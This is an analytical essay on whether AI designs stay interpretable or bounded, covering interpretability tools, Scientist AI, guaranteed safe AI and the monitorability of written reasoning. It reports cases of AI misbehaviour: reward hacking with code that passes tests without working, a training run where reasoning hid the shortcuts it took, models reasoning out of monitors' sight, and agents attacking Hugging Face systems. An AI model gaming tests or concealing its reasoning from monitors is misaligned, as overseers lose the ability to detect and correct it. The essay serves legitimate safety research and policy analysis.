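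But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could learn to use certain phrases as a private code that helps recover the numbers but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring of a model's internal activity, which suggests that these methods still need work.

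Interpretability tools are still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The older method averaged measurements from many positions in a text, including some very noisy ones. The new one groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. They present it as an early result.

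### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Ordinary networks may never have been as tangled as researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole seems to be one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted just 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure.

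He also returned to InceptionV1, an older image model that had helped persuade researchers that superposition was a serious problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were readable. He kept the model's size and training data the same but added improvements that other designers had developed to help deep networks learn, and 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret.

If this holds more widely, it weakens part of the lock-in argument. Engineers had adopted those improvements for performance, and readability was a side effect. Pressure for capable models could then make some of them easier to understand, and there would be much less reason to pay 100 times as much for a sparse network.

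Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. His figures for Qwen come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. Readable neurons alone would also not make a whole network readable, because people would still have to work out how the neurons combine. In a network with a million neurons, 3 percent unexplained would be 30,000 neurons. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, thinks at least some of the results from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, should transfer to the leading laboratories' models, but notes that outsiders cannot check because the laboratories keep their architectures secret.

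### How far tools can replace readable designs

For language models, explaining an ordinary network after training is currently more useful than building an interpretable one. Anthropic's tools have found problems in models that people use, while the most thoroughly understood sparse circuits handle quotation marks and brackets. On this evidence, no interpretable design was ready to compete with the leading models. But few teams have tried to build one, and the penalty for interpretability might have fallen with more work, so the world may have lost the chance to find out whether a competitive design was possible.

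It is harder to say whether the tools will ever be good enough. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks a day, and in ten of them a model is hiding something dangerous. If the monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless tasks, reviewers get nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, and one dangerous case goes undetected. Such a monitor would be a useful addition to a company's other safeguards, but relying on it alone would be reckless.

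Readable designs would not automatically do better. Steerling's concept layer could mislead people in much the same way as a written description of an activation, and people would still have to interpret even a perfectly readable network. A sparse model as capable as today's leading systems would have extremely large circuits, and Gao and colleagues expect people to need AI's help interpreting them.

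The two approaches can also be combined. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with simple translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary network, it became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar change in a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse networks to match a large model only on important subjects such as deception, which would cost much less than replacing the whole model.

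Small readable networks could also help researchers test explanation tools. Researchers can rarely tell whether an explanation of a large model is correct, because they don't know how the model actually works. They have a good idea of how the quotation-mark circuit works, so they could apply an explanation tool to that network and see what the tool gets wrong. A sparse network can be useful for this without competing with commercial models, but the research needs continued funding.

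## Bounded designs and the pull towards general agents

Designers can also make a system safer by limiting what it does, even if nobody can follow its internal workings. The limit can apply to how the system reaches an answer, which tasks it handles, whether it has goals, or which actions it may take. Researchers have proposed a design for each kind, and all have to compete with general agents that work unattended.

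### Checking the steps

Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, proposed in 2022 to limit how a system reaches its answers. Ought calls a system process-based if it consists of steps that people can understand and developers train each step by judging it directly. The opposite is an outcome-based system, whose parts developers adjust together to improve one final measure, a method called end-to-end training. People already trust many things because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes do it.

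One of Ought's examples is an adviser on business decisions. Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a product. In a process-based adviser, one part estimates that 50,000 people will buy it, another that each sale will bring in £20 after the cost of making the item, and a third that the launch will have fixed costs of £800,000. A fourth part combines the estimates:

50,000 × £20 − £800,000 = £200,000 profit.

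A manager can check each figure and see that the launch breaks even at 40,000 sales before the company spends anything. Developers train each part on examples of people doing that step well, or on people's ratings of it.

An end-to-end adviser is a single network that recommends whether to launch a product. It is trained on past decisions and the returns that followed, and adjusted until its choices would have earned more. It might find patterns that no manager would. But a company that launches 20 products a year gets only 20 new results a year to learn from, and may wait years for each one. Ought expects process-based systems to do better on long-range questions like this because good outcome data is scarce. An end-to-end adviser may also learn to raise the measured return in ways the company would not want, such as skipping safety checks when the damage appears only after the measurement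 ends.

A process-based system can turn into an end-to-end one gradually. Suppose the part that estimates fixed costs always reports £600,000 instead of £800,000, so the adviser forecasts a profit of £400,000. Developers could repair that part. Or they could train all the parts together on the final profit, and training might correct the forecast by lowering expected sales to 40,000:

40,000 × £20 − £600,000 = £200,000.

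The forecast is now right, but both estimates behind it are wrong. A manager who used the sales estimate to order stock would end up 10,000 items short.

Ought's example of this problem is MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and shogi. It has separate networks for representing a position, predicting how it will change and evaluating it. DeepMind trained these networks together, so nothing required any of them to represent the game in a way people could understand, even though each appears to have a clear job.

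### Limits on tasks, goals and actions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested limiting each system's task in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. His "comprehensive AI services" would be a large collection of systems with defined jobs, including designing and testing new services. Together they could do what a general agent does, but none of them would need broad goals. The company would get its sales forecast from one service and its factory plan from another. Ought places this between the two extremes, since each service has a clear role but developers may train it end to end. The manager could replace a bad forecasting service without changing anything else, though she might never learn how it made its forecasts.

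In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, the ability to act and goals. They propose a design, Scientist AI, that would keep the intelligence, have no goals and act only by giving probabilities. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Scientist AI could estimate the chance that a product would sell more than 40,000 units without preferring that the company launch it.

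Today's assistants learn partly from how people react to their answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build the system, argues that this teaches them to "care" about the effects of what they say. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and nobody would reward it for what happened after it answered. The data would also distinguish claims from facts. If the sales director writes that 50,000 people will buy the product, the Predictor would learn as a fact only that the director wrote it, and would have to estimate whether they will buy it.

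The Predictor could also act as a guardrail for other systems by blocking risky actions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the probability of harm if the system acts, p₁, with the probability if it does nothing, p₀:

excess risk = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)).

If an action would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the excess is about 2.3, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action.

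The same paper proves a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor:

probability ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. Both arguments are reasonable, but the theorem does not prove them, and its bound is weak if either number is large.

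Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would limit actions. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. Suppose the company has £500,000 in cash and requires the chance of running out to be below 1 percent. With fixed costs of £800,000 it runs out if it sells fewer than 15,000 units, because

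(£800,000 − £500,000)/£20 = 15,000.

The world model gives a probability for each level of sales. If the verifier can use the model to prove that sales have less than a 1 percent chance of falling below 15,000, the adviser may go ahead. The adviser can be an opaque network. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

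### Which approach sustains itself?

Ought argued that process-based and end-to-end systems could both last once established, but that developers are more likely to be drawn towards end-to-end training. Developers who start with meaningful steps can always choose a final measure and adjust every part to improve it, which nearly always works. The parts then lose their separate meanings, as the sales estimate did, and restoring those meanings would mean giving up some of the improvement.

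A process-based system might protect itself by checking its own changes:

1. One part suggests a change that would improve results, and gives its reasons.
2. Another part weighs the costs and benefits.
3. It rejects the change if any component would no longer have a clear job of its own.

Ought conceded that this is a weaker force. It protects only individual systems, and it assumes a fairly sharp line between components with a clear job and those without one. In 2022 Ought still considered process-based systems ahead in one sense, because most software used little machine learning and used it mainly for small, readable steps. But it also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI were better equipped to train on outcomes, and that their researchers preferred to do so even where it worked worse.

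A commenter on the post asked why the people maintaining a system would want the rule in the third step, since they would be under strong pressure to train the whole system for the result they wanted. The objection seems right, because Ought had explained how a system could preserve limits that its owners value, but not why they would go on valuing them. In terms of Arthur's model, end-to-end training has increasing returns, and process-based systems have only a policy against switching to counter them.

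According to another comment, the owners have one selfish reason to be careful. A system trained only on outcomes may fail when conditions differ from those in training, which can hurt its owners as well as other people. But the owners might respond with more testing and still keep the end-to-end system.

The commenter who made the objection thought that process-based systems could win another way, through reusable modules. The developers of a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or they could combine a general vision network with a general movement network, using a shared way of describing objects. If a separate end-to-end network costs $2 million to train, 100 kinds of robot cost $200 million. If the shared modules cost $20 million once and $100,000 to adapt to each kind, the total is $30 million. A company would then keep the modules because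 they save money, whether or not it wanted a system people could understand. The saving is $1.7 million for each kind of robot, so it disappears if the modules add that much to the cost of running each kind. The commenter therefore limited the claim to cases where training costs more than use.

Reuse did become normal in AI, but mostly in a form that favours general models. The commenter had already noticed that only the biggest companies trained language models from scratch, and was unsure whether the versions others adapted had the safety of process-based systems. Today one general model can write software, answer customers' questions and plan a marketing campaign, so the reusable module is often the general model, and companies get the savings of reuse without clear boundaries between parts.

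### Turning tools into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people will not keep AI limited to tools, which supply information and leave people to act on it. According to Branwen, agents have an economic advantage because they don't wait for a person to approve each step. They should also become more capable, because a system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run will learn faster than one that waits for instructions.

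The economic argument has held up well. Checking an agent's work can cost far more than the work, so companies have a reason to stop checking. Bengio and colleagues likewise think that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more autonomous systems. Language models are the clearest precedent. A model that only predicts text has no goals, as Bengio and colleagues note, but developers used scaffolding and reinforcement learning to turn such models into agents.

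Scientist AI could also be turned into an agent, as its designers acknowledge. A user could ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software take that action, report the result back to it and ask again. The whole loop would be an agent, even though each answer would be only a prediction. The guarantees in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper do not cover agents built this way.

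Such an agent might still be safer than today's. If training worked as intended, the Predictor would have no hidden aims, and the agent's goals would be in the surrounding software, where people could read and change them. The main danger would then come from whoever chose the goal. So Branwen's argument is a good reason to doubt that Scientist AI would remain only an adviser, but it does not refute the case for building agents around an honest predictor. The more serious threat is that a company would train the whole loop on results to make the agent more effective. That would bring back the pull Ought described and remove the property that made the Predictor trustworthy.

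Branwen's argument about capability is harder to settle. Bengio and colleagues say that a system can use probabilities to design experiments without being an agent. For example, it could estimate how much each of ten experiments would reduce uncertainty, and a scientist could run the most informative one. This seems workable for a laboratory that runs one experiment a week, but less so for a system that requires thousands of small choices an hour, unless software makes them.

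Branwen's argument also applies to Drexler's services, because a customer can connect them through a coordinating program. If developers trained that program on overall results, it would be a general agent that used the services as tools. The argument applies less to guaranteed safe AI, which lets an agent act with the verifier's approval instead of a person's.

### The record of general methods

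In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Ought cited the shift to end-to-end systems in image and language research, and said nobody knew how to make the older, more structured systems competitive on standard tests.

This record counts most against process-based systems, because people have to choose the steps and may not know the best ones. It matters less for Scientist AI, which would be a large neural network with a different training objective. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become both safer and more accurate with more computing power. If they are right, Sutton's lesson would favour it. Guaranteed safe AI needs a structured world model, but developers could still train the agent itself by whatever method worked best.

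Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven safety techniques by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were Scientist AI and iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, much as Ought proposed. But Dung and Mai expect, without having measured it, that both would have a large performance penalty, which private laboratories are unlikely to accept for fear of falling behind. The ranking is tentative because their table shows no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification, while their text mentions both as possible.

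Their analysis also gives a reason to want alternatives, even imperfect ones. The cheap techniques all fit today's way of training models, and they share almost all of their weaknesses. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but ten that always fail in the same cases are no better than one.

### What a proof can cover

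A proof about the product launch would be only as good as the world model behind it. Suppose the model leaves out the possibility that a rival releases a cheaper version in the same month. The verifier could correctly prove that, according to the model, the chance of selling under 15,000 units is less than 1 percent, when the real chance is 20 percent. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee relative to the world model. They want the model to cover every effect that matters for safety and, if feasible, to err on the side of caution.

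This limits how much a stronger proof can help. Suppose a proof puts the chance of harm at no more than one in a million if the world model is adequate, but there is a 1 percent chance that it isn't. In the worst case, the total chance of harm is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 percent, which is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Making the proof ten times stronger would change almost nothing. Halving the chance of a bad model would halve the risk.

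In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. Mistakes in what a system observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues more optimistically that agents could learn simplified world models that people can analyse formally, and cites work that measures how much error the simplification introduces. That would help with errors researchers can measure, but not with a rival that nobody thought to include.

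The specification can also leave things out. A rule about running out of cash does not protect a customer whom the product injures. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is hard to define formally in general, and suggest using several specifications, or definitions suited to a particular setting.

Proofs work much better for software, because a program is already a precise object. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, that in DARPA's HACMS programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a piloted helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Proofs have historically become much harder to produce as systems grow, but AI could help. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a small program can check it, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it.

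### Money and results by late 2026

The four proposals have reached different stages. Ought developed a research assistant called Elicit. Drexler described a whole market, so no single product can show whether he was right. The best-funded efforts are LawZero's work on Scientist AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed.

Some funders have backed the idea. LawZero launched in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. The sum is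 large for a research non-profit, but it is less than 0.05 percent of the roughly $740 billion that four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. LawZero (2026) also announced in July that Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips for today's AI, had donated computing so that LawZero could train and test core parts of its system at scale.

The results so far are mostly theoretical. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues specified what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but gave no finished algorithm for it. Their 2025 plan was to first adapt an existing leading model into a guardrail, and later train a Scientist AI from scratch. The first practical product may therefore make conventional agents safer and more attractive to buyers before any replacement is ready.

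Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme funded by ARIA, a British government agency that backs ambitious research. It began in mid-2024. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. The plan included paying a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for this purpose.

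ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the teams that applied. The programme moved £18 million, almost a third of its budget, into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann, who had taken over as director, also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely.

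A public agency that wanted a safer approach stopped funding specialised systems because the leading design was improving so quickly. This is some of the clearest evidence of the pull towards general models, and it involved no pressure from an army or a paying customer. The decision may well have been correct, since a specialised system that arrived after a better general one would have helped nobody. But a design can lose support this way before anyone has built it, even from a funder that shares its designers' aims.

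The tools may still put limits on general models. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use them in training, with a proof checker providing the score. This would fit the companies' established training method, so they wouldn't need to change to a new paradigm. A proof has to cover every case, whereas an AI system can sometimes pass software tests by exploiting gaps in them.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The team behind an earlier project on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their work, and is now testing the approach with companies. The cybersecurity work ranges from protecting code on millions of Android devices to containing AI agents. A container around a general agent, if proven secure, would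 be a bounded design, and companies would probably accept it more readily than a replacement for the agent.

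## Written reasoning as a present-day test

Most interpretable and bounded designs are still prototypes, so it is hard to know whether they would have succeeded with more money. Written reasoning is a better test of the lock-in argument because the leading models already produce it. People can read at least part of how a model reached its answer, and the next few years should show whether they can still do so despite the demand for cheaper and more capable models.

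### A side effect of better performance

Developers taught models to reason in writing to make them more capable, and easier oversight was a side benefit. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) traces the company's use of the method to a research project called RLSlow. In mid-2023, the project's results convinced him and his colleagues that they could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought.

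Writing improves a transformer's performance by letting it perform more sequential steps. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and later tokens can use what the layers computed for earlier ones. But a result from the last layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. A model with 100 layers therefore has 100 steps in a row to produce a one-token answer. If it writes 1,000 tokens of working first, it can perform about 100,000 steps in a row.

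That is also why a model's written reasoning is informative. If a problem needs more than 100 steps in a row, some of the calculation has to go through the text, where people can see it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier research that found this for sufficiently difficult tasks. In OpenAI's tests for *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reading it worked far better than looking only at a model's actions and answers.

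The written reasoning is an incomplete record. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that leaves out the information people need from reasoning that includes it in a form they can't easily understand. A model may also solve an easy problem without writing any steps.

### Reasoning without words

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words. One version uses the model's final internal state, instead of a written token, as the next input. Another, called recurrent depth or looping, runs the same text through some of the model's layers several times before writing each token. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, but it can do more computation between tokens.

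Take a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and an internal state of 8,000 numbers, with 16 bits for each number. The two methods compare like this:

| | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Information carried per step | At most 17 bits | At most 128,000 bits |
| Computing per step | One pass through the layers | One pass, or part of one |
| Examples to learn from | Huge amounts of human and AI text | None |
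| Readability | Ordinary language | Numbers that need translating |

A token carries at most 17 bits, enough to distinguish 131,072 (2¹⁷) possible tokens. The figure for latent reasoning is also an upper limit, and a real model would use only a fraction of it. But the difference is so large that an internal state could hold several tentative ideas at once, while a token specifies only one word.

Latent reasoning does not automatically save computing. If a model normally writes 1,000 tokens and a new version runs all its layers four times for each token, the new version uses less computing only if it writes fewer than 250. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two looped Ouro models on eight kinds of task. On most tasks, the amount they wrote stayed fairly stable as the number of loops changed, so going from four loops to eight would have roughly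 doubled the computing for each answer. A model that learned to write less as it looped more could avoid some of that increase.

The same study found no significant link between changes in the reasoning's length and changes in how well a monitor could use it. The correlation was 0.248 across 32 comparisons, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, a company probably cannot tell whether a looped model's reasoning remains useful just by checking that the model writes as much as before.

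Training a model to reason without words is harder. A model that has read millions of worked solutions can already write something like a useful argument, and reinforcement learning can build on that, but nobody has examples of the right internal numbers. Developers usually have to work out how each loop contributed to an error, which takes more memory and becomes less stable as the number of loops grows. One researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, thought these difficulties made it quite unlikely that the model ran anything like 100 passes before each token.

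Increasing returns partly protect written reasoning, the safer option. Companies have large collections of it to train new models on, and a model that reasoned only in internal numbers could make much less use of them. But a looped model that still writes out its reasoning can learn from the same collections as an ordinary model. A company can therefore add a few loops without giving up its data, and add more later, much as developers replaced some attention layers with Mamba layers.

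### A warning from rival companies

In July 2025, 41 researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that written reasoning offers a unique opportunity to check AI systems for the intent to misbehave. They acknowledged that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed, and recommended using such checks alongside other safety methods.

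Korbak and colleagues also warned that this opportunity may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Those decisions include the choice of architecture, since latent reasoning could move a model's reasoning out of the text. The request carried unusual authority because many of the people making it worked for the companies it addressed. It still left those companies free to accept the loss of readable reasoning after weighing it.

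Because the warning came early, companies that gave up readable reasoning for a small gain in performance could hardly say that nobody had known better if the harm turned out to be larger. The case would come close to third-degree path dependence, the avoidable kind of lock-in.

### The report about Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, which alarmed many safety researchers, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper, responded within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. For a model with 100 layers, a factor of two would mean 200 steps per token instead of 100, which is still far fewer than the 100,000 steps that 1,000 written tokens allow.

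Several critics became less worried after this answer, but they still worried about where the technique might lead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, feared that companies would increase the number of loops until models reasoned almost entirely in internal numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about twice GPT-4's depth, but thought a gradual slide towards many loops would be very bad.

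Alex Mallen expected that groups of agents might start exchanging internal numbers because it is more efficient than exchanging text, and that companies would then find it hugely expensive to go back, as the theory of lock-in would predict. Going back does seem likely to become more expensive with each step. A company could drop a few loops from a model like Astra and lose some performance but keep a model that writes, whereas a company whose agents had learned to work together without text would have to retrain them and rebuild much of the software around them.

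Companies also have selfish reasons to keep reasoning readable. Greenblatt and his fellow investigators relied heavily on written reasoning to find out how OpenAI's models came to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Micah Carroll of OpenAI predicted that monitoring would soon become a major bottleneck for responsible developers. A company that cannot find out why its agents misbehave will struggle to fix them, and customers may stop trusting them.

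*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that readable reasoning is valuable to the developer but points out that it also protects everyone else. Companies will therefore tend to give up too much of it. This is a milder form of the usual problem of external harm, because the company bears part of the loss. Suppose that readable reasoning saves a developer $50 million a year in investigations and repairs, and spares other people $500 million a year in damage. The developer would give it up for a technique worth $60 million a year, even though the net loss to society would be $490 million a year.

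### When training changes the text

A company can also lose readable reasoning without changing the architecture. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks right but describes less of what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work otherwise. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

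| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61 percent |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26 percent |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 1,000 shortcuts it took at the start, it took 1,260 at the end. The number it did not mention in its reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

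Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although small runs may not predict exactly how a leading model would behave.

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough to stop them from changing it. In the experiments for *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained a small model to solve puzzles and penalised certain words only in its final answers. A model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, so reasoning that avoids a word makes an answer without that word more likely, and training then reinforces both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a badly chosen reward can make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

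Customers' demands could increase this pressure. Customers who pay for every token want short reasoning, and those who read the reasoning may want it tidy and polite. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains that training for brevity, style or even readability could make the text a less reliable guide to what happened inside the model. Demand for agents could also add to this pressure. Pachocki notes that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.

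Many customers never see the full text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed companies' products in May 2026 and found that OpenAI supplied summaries of its models' reasoning, and that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. This removes one source of pressure, because customers cannot complain about text they don't see. But they would also hardly notice if the text became less informative, so they are unlikely to pay a developer to keep it informative.

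Some damage from training may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models specifically to be easier to monitor worked whether or not their reasoning had become less useful. Nobody has yet established how well the gains survive further training. If they last, a company that made this mistake could correct it without replacing its model, which would be much easier than changing architecture.

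### Models that need fewer words

Models also write down less of their reasoning simply because they get better. Someone learning arithmetic writes down every step of 17 × 6, while a practised person leaves the steps out because they know the answer is 102, not because they want to hide anything.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links this change to pre-training. A standard measure of a model's skill at predicting text is its perplexity,

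perplexity = e^(average of −log p),

where −log p is the penalty that pre-training reduces. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it one in six has a perplexity of 6. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pre-training can solve more without writing anything down. They warn that this ability is an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

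draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence for the same link and asked all the leading companies to publish their own figures. Lower perplexity is one of the main things developers want from pre-training. If the link holds, ordinary progress will make reasoning less visible even at a company that avoids loops and never penalises the text.

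The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported a large jump in this ability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could manage only problems estimated at about six minutes. When OpenAI released Astra, AISI had warned that the model's result might be too high because it could have seen some of the problems in training.

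AISI interviewed 25 experts for a May 2026 report on how oversight could get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that by December, many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

Astra is also better than an earlier OpenAI model at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning. This matters because text that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor performance at this as reassuring. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 percent of medium-length reasoning texts, compared with 16.1 percent for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the ability had grown during Astra's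 reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models.

### How much of the loss is a choice?

Funders can influence how many loops a company uses and what it rewards in training. They have much less influence over losses that come from growing ability, because almost any successful way of making models better at predicting text seems to cause these losses. Slower progress would delay them, but a buyer could not avoid them by choosing another equally capable design, unless that design made reasoning readable in some new way.

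It therefore matters why Astra's reasoning became less informative. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to higher intelligence, and denies that recurrent depth or direct pressure on the reasoning had much to do with it. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions this explanation. Based on general ability alone, Astra should have been able to solve five-to-nine-minute problems without writing, but AISI's estimate at the time was about 30 minutes. The paper suggests that some other change in architecture or training explains the difference.

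OpenAI knows far more about how it built Astra, but it also has a stake in the answer. Its own study is consistent with both explanations, since Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. The clearest evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and publishing how much each can solve without writing out its reasoning.

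If OpenAI is right, that is worse for safety but gives little support to the lock-in argument, because different funders would have ended up with much the same problem. If looping or training explains much of the change, companies still have a choice, and the case seems to fit the argument better.

Some people at OpenAI think readable reasoning was never a sound basis for safety. Joshua Achiam argues that it was always going to be too fragile, and that efforts to understand models should go far beyond it. Another employee, known as roon, predicts that tools for reading models' internal activity will outperform written reasoning within a year. Greenblatt doubts they will be good enough by then, and suspects they could overtake written reasoning only if it had lost nearly all its value.

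Achiam is probably right that written reasoning will not last as a main safeguard, but that is a poor reason to give it up early. If AI systems take over much of AI research in the next few years, readable reasoning may be most useful then, while people are deciding how far to trust them. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation similarly objects that a useful method is worth keeping until there is a long-term replacement.

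### What companies have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific promise. The Decoder reports that it has committed not to apply direct optimisation pressure to the reasoning of its leading models. Google also says that it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accidental penalty to explain why. These promises cover deliberate pressure, but not accidents, effects that spread from the final answer, or changes in architecture.

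In its report on Astra, OpenAI goes further in one respect, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. This commitment could apply whatever caused the degradation. But the report does not specify the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra is to it, and OpenAI could move it if a rival released a more capable model with more loops.

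Disclosure would make such promises easier to check. The 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate how well people can monitor their models and to report the results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, explains that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers report this to the EU's AI Office. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, so that others can see which one failed first.

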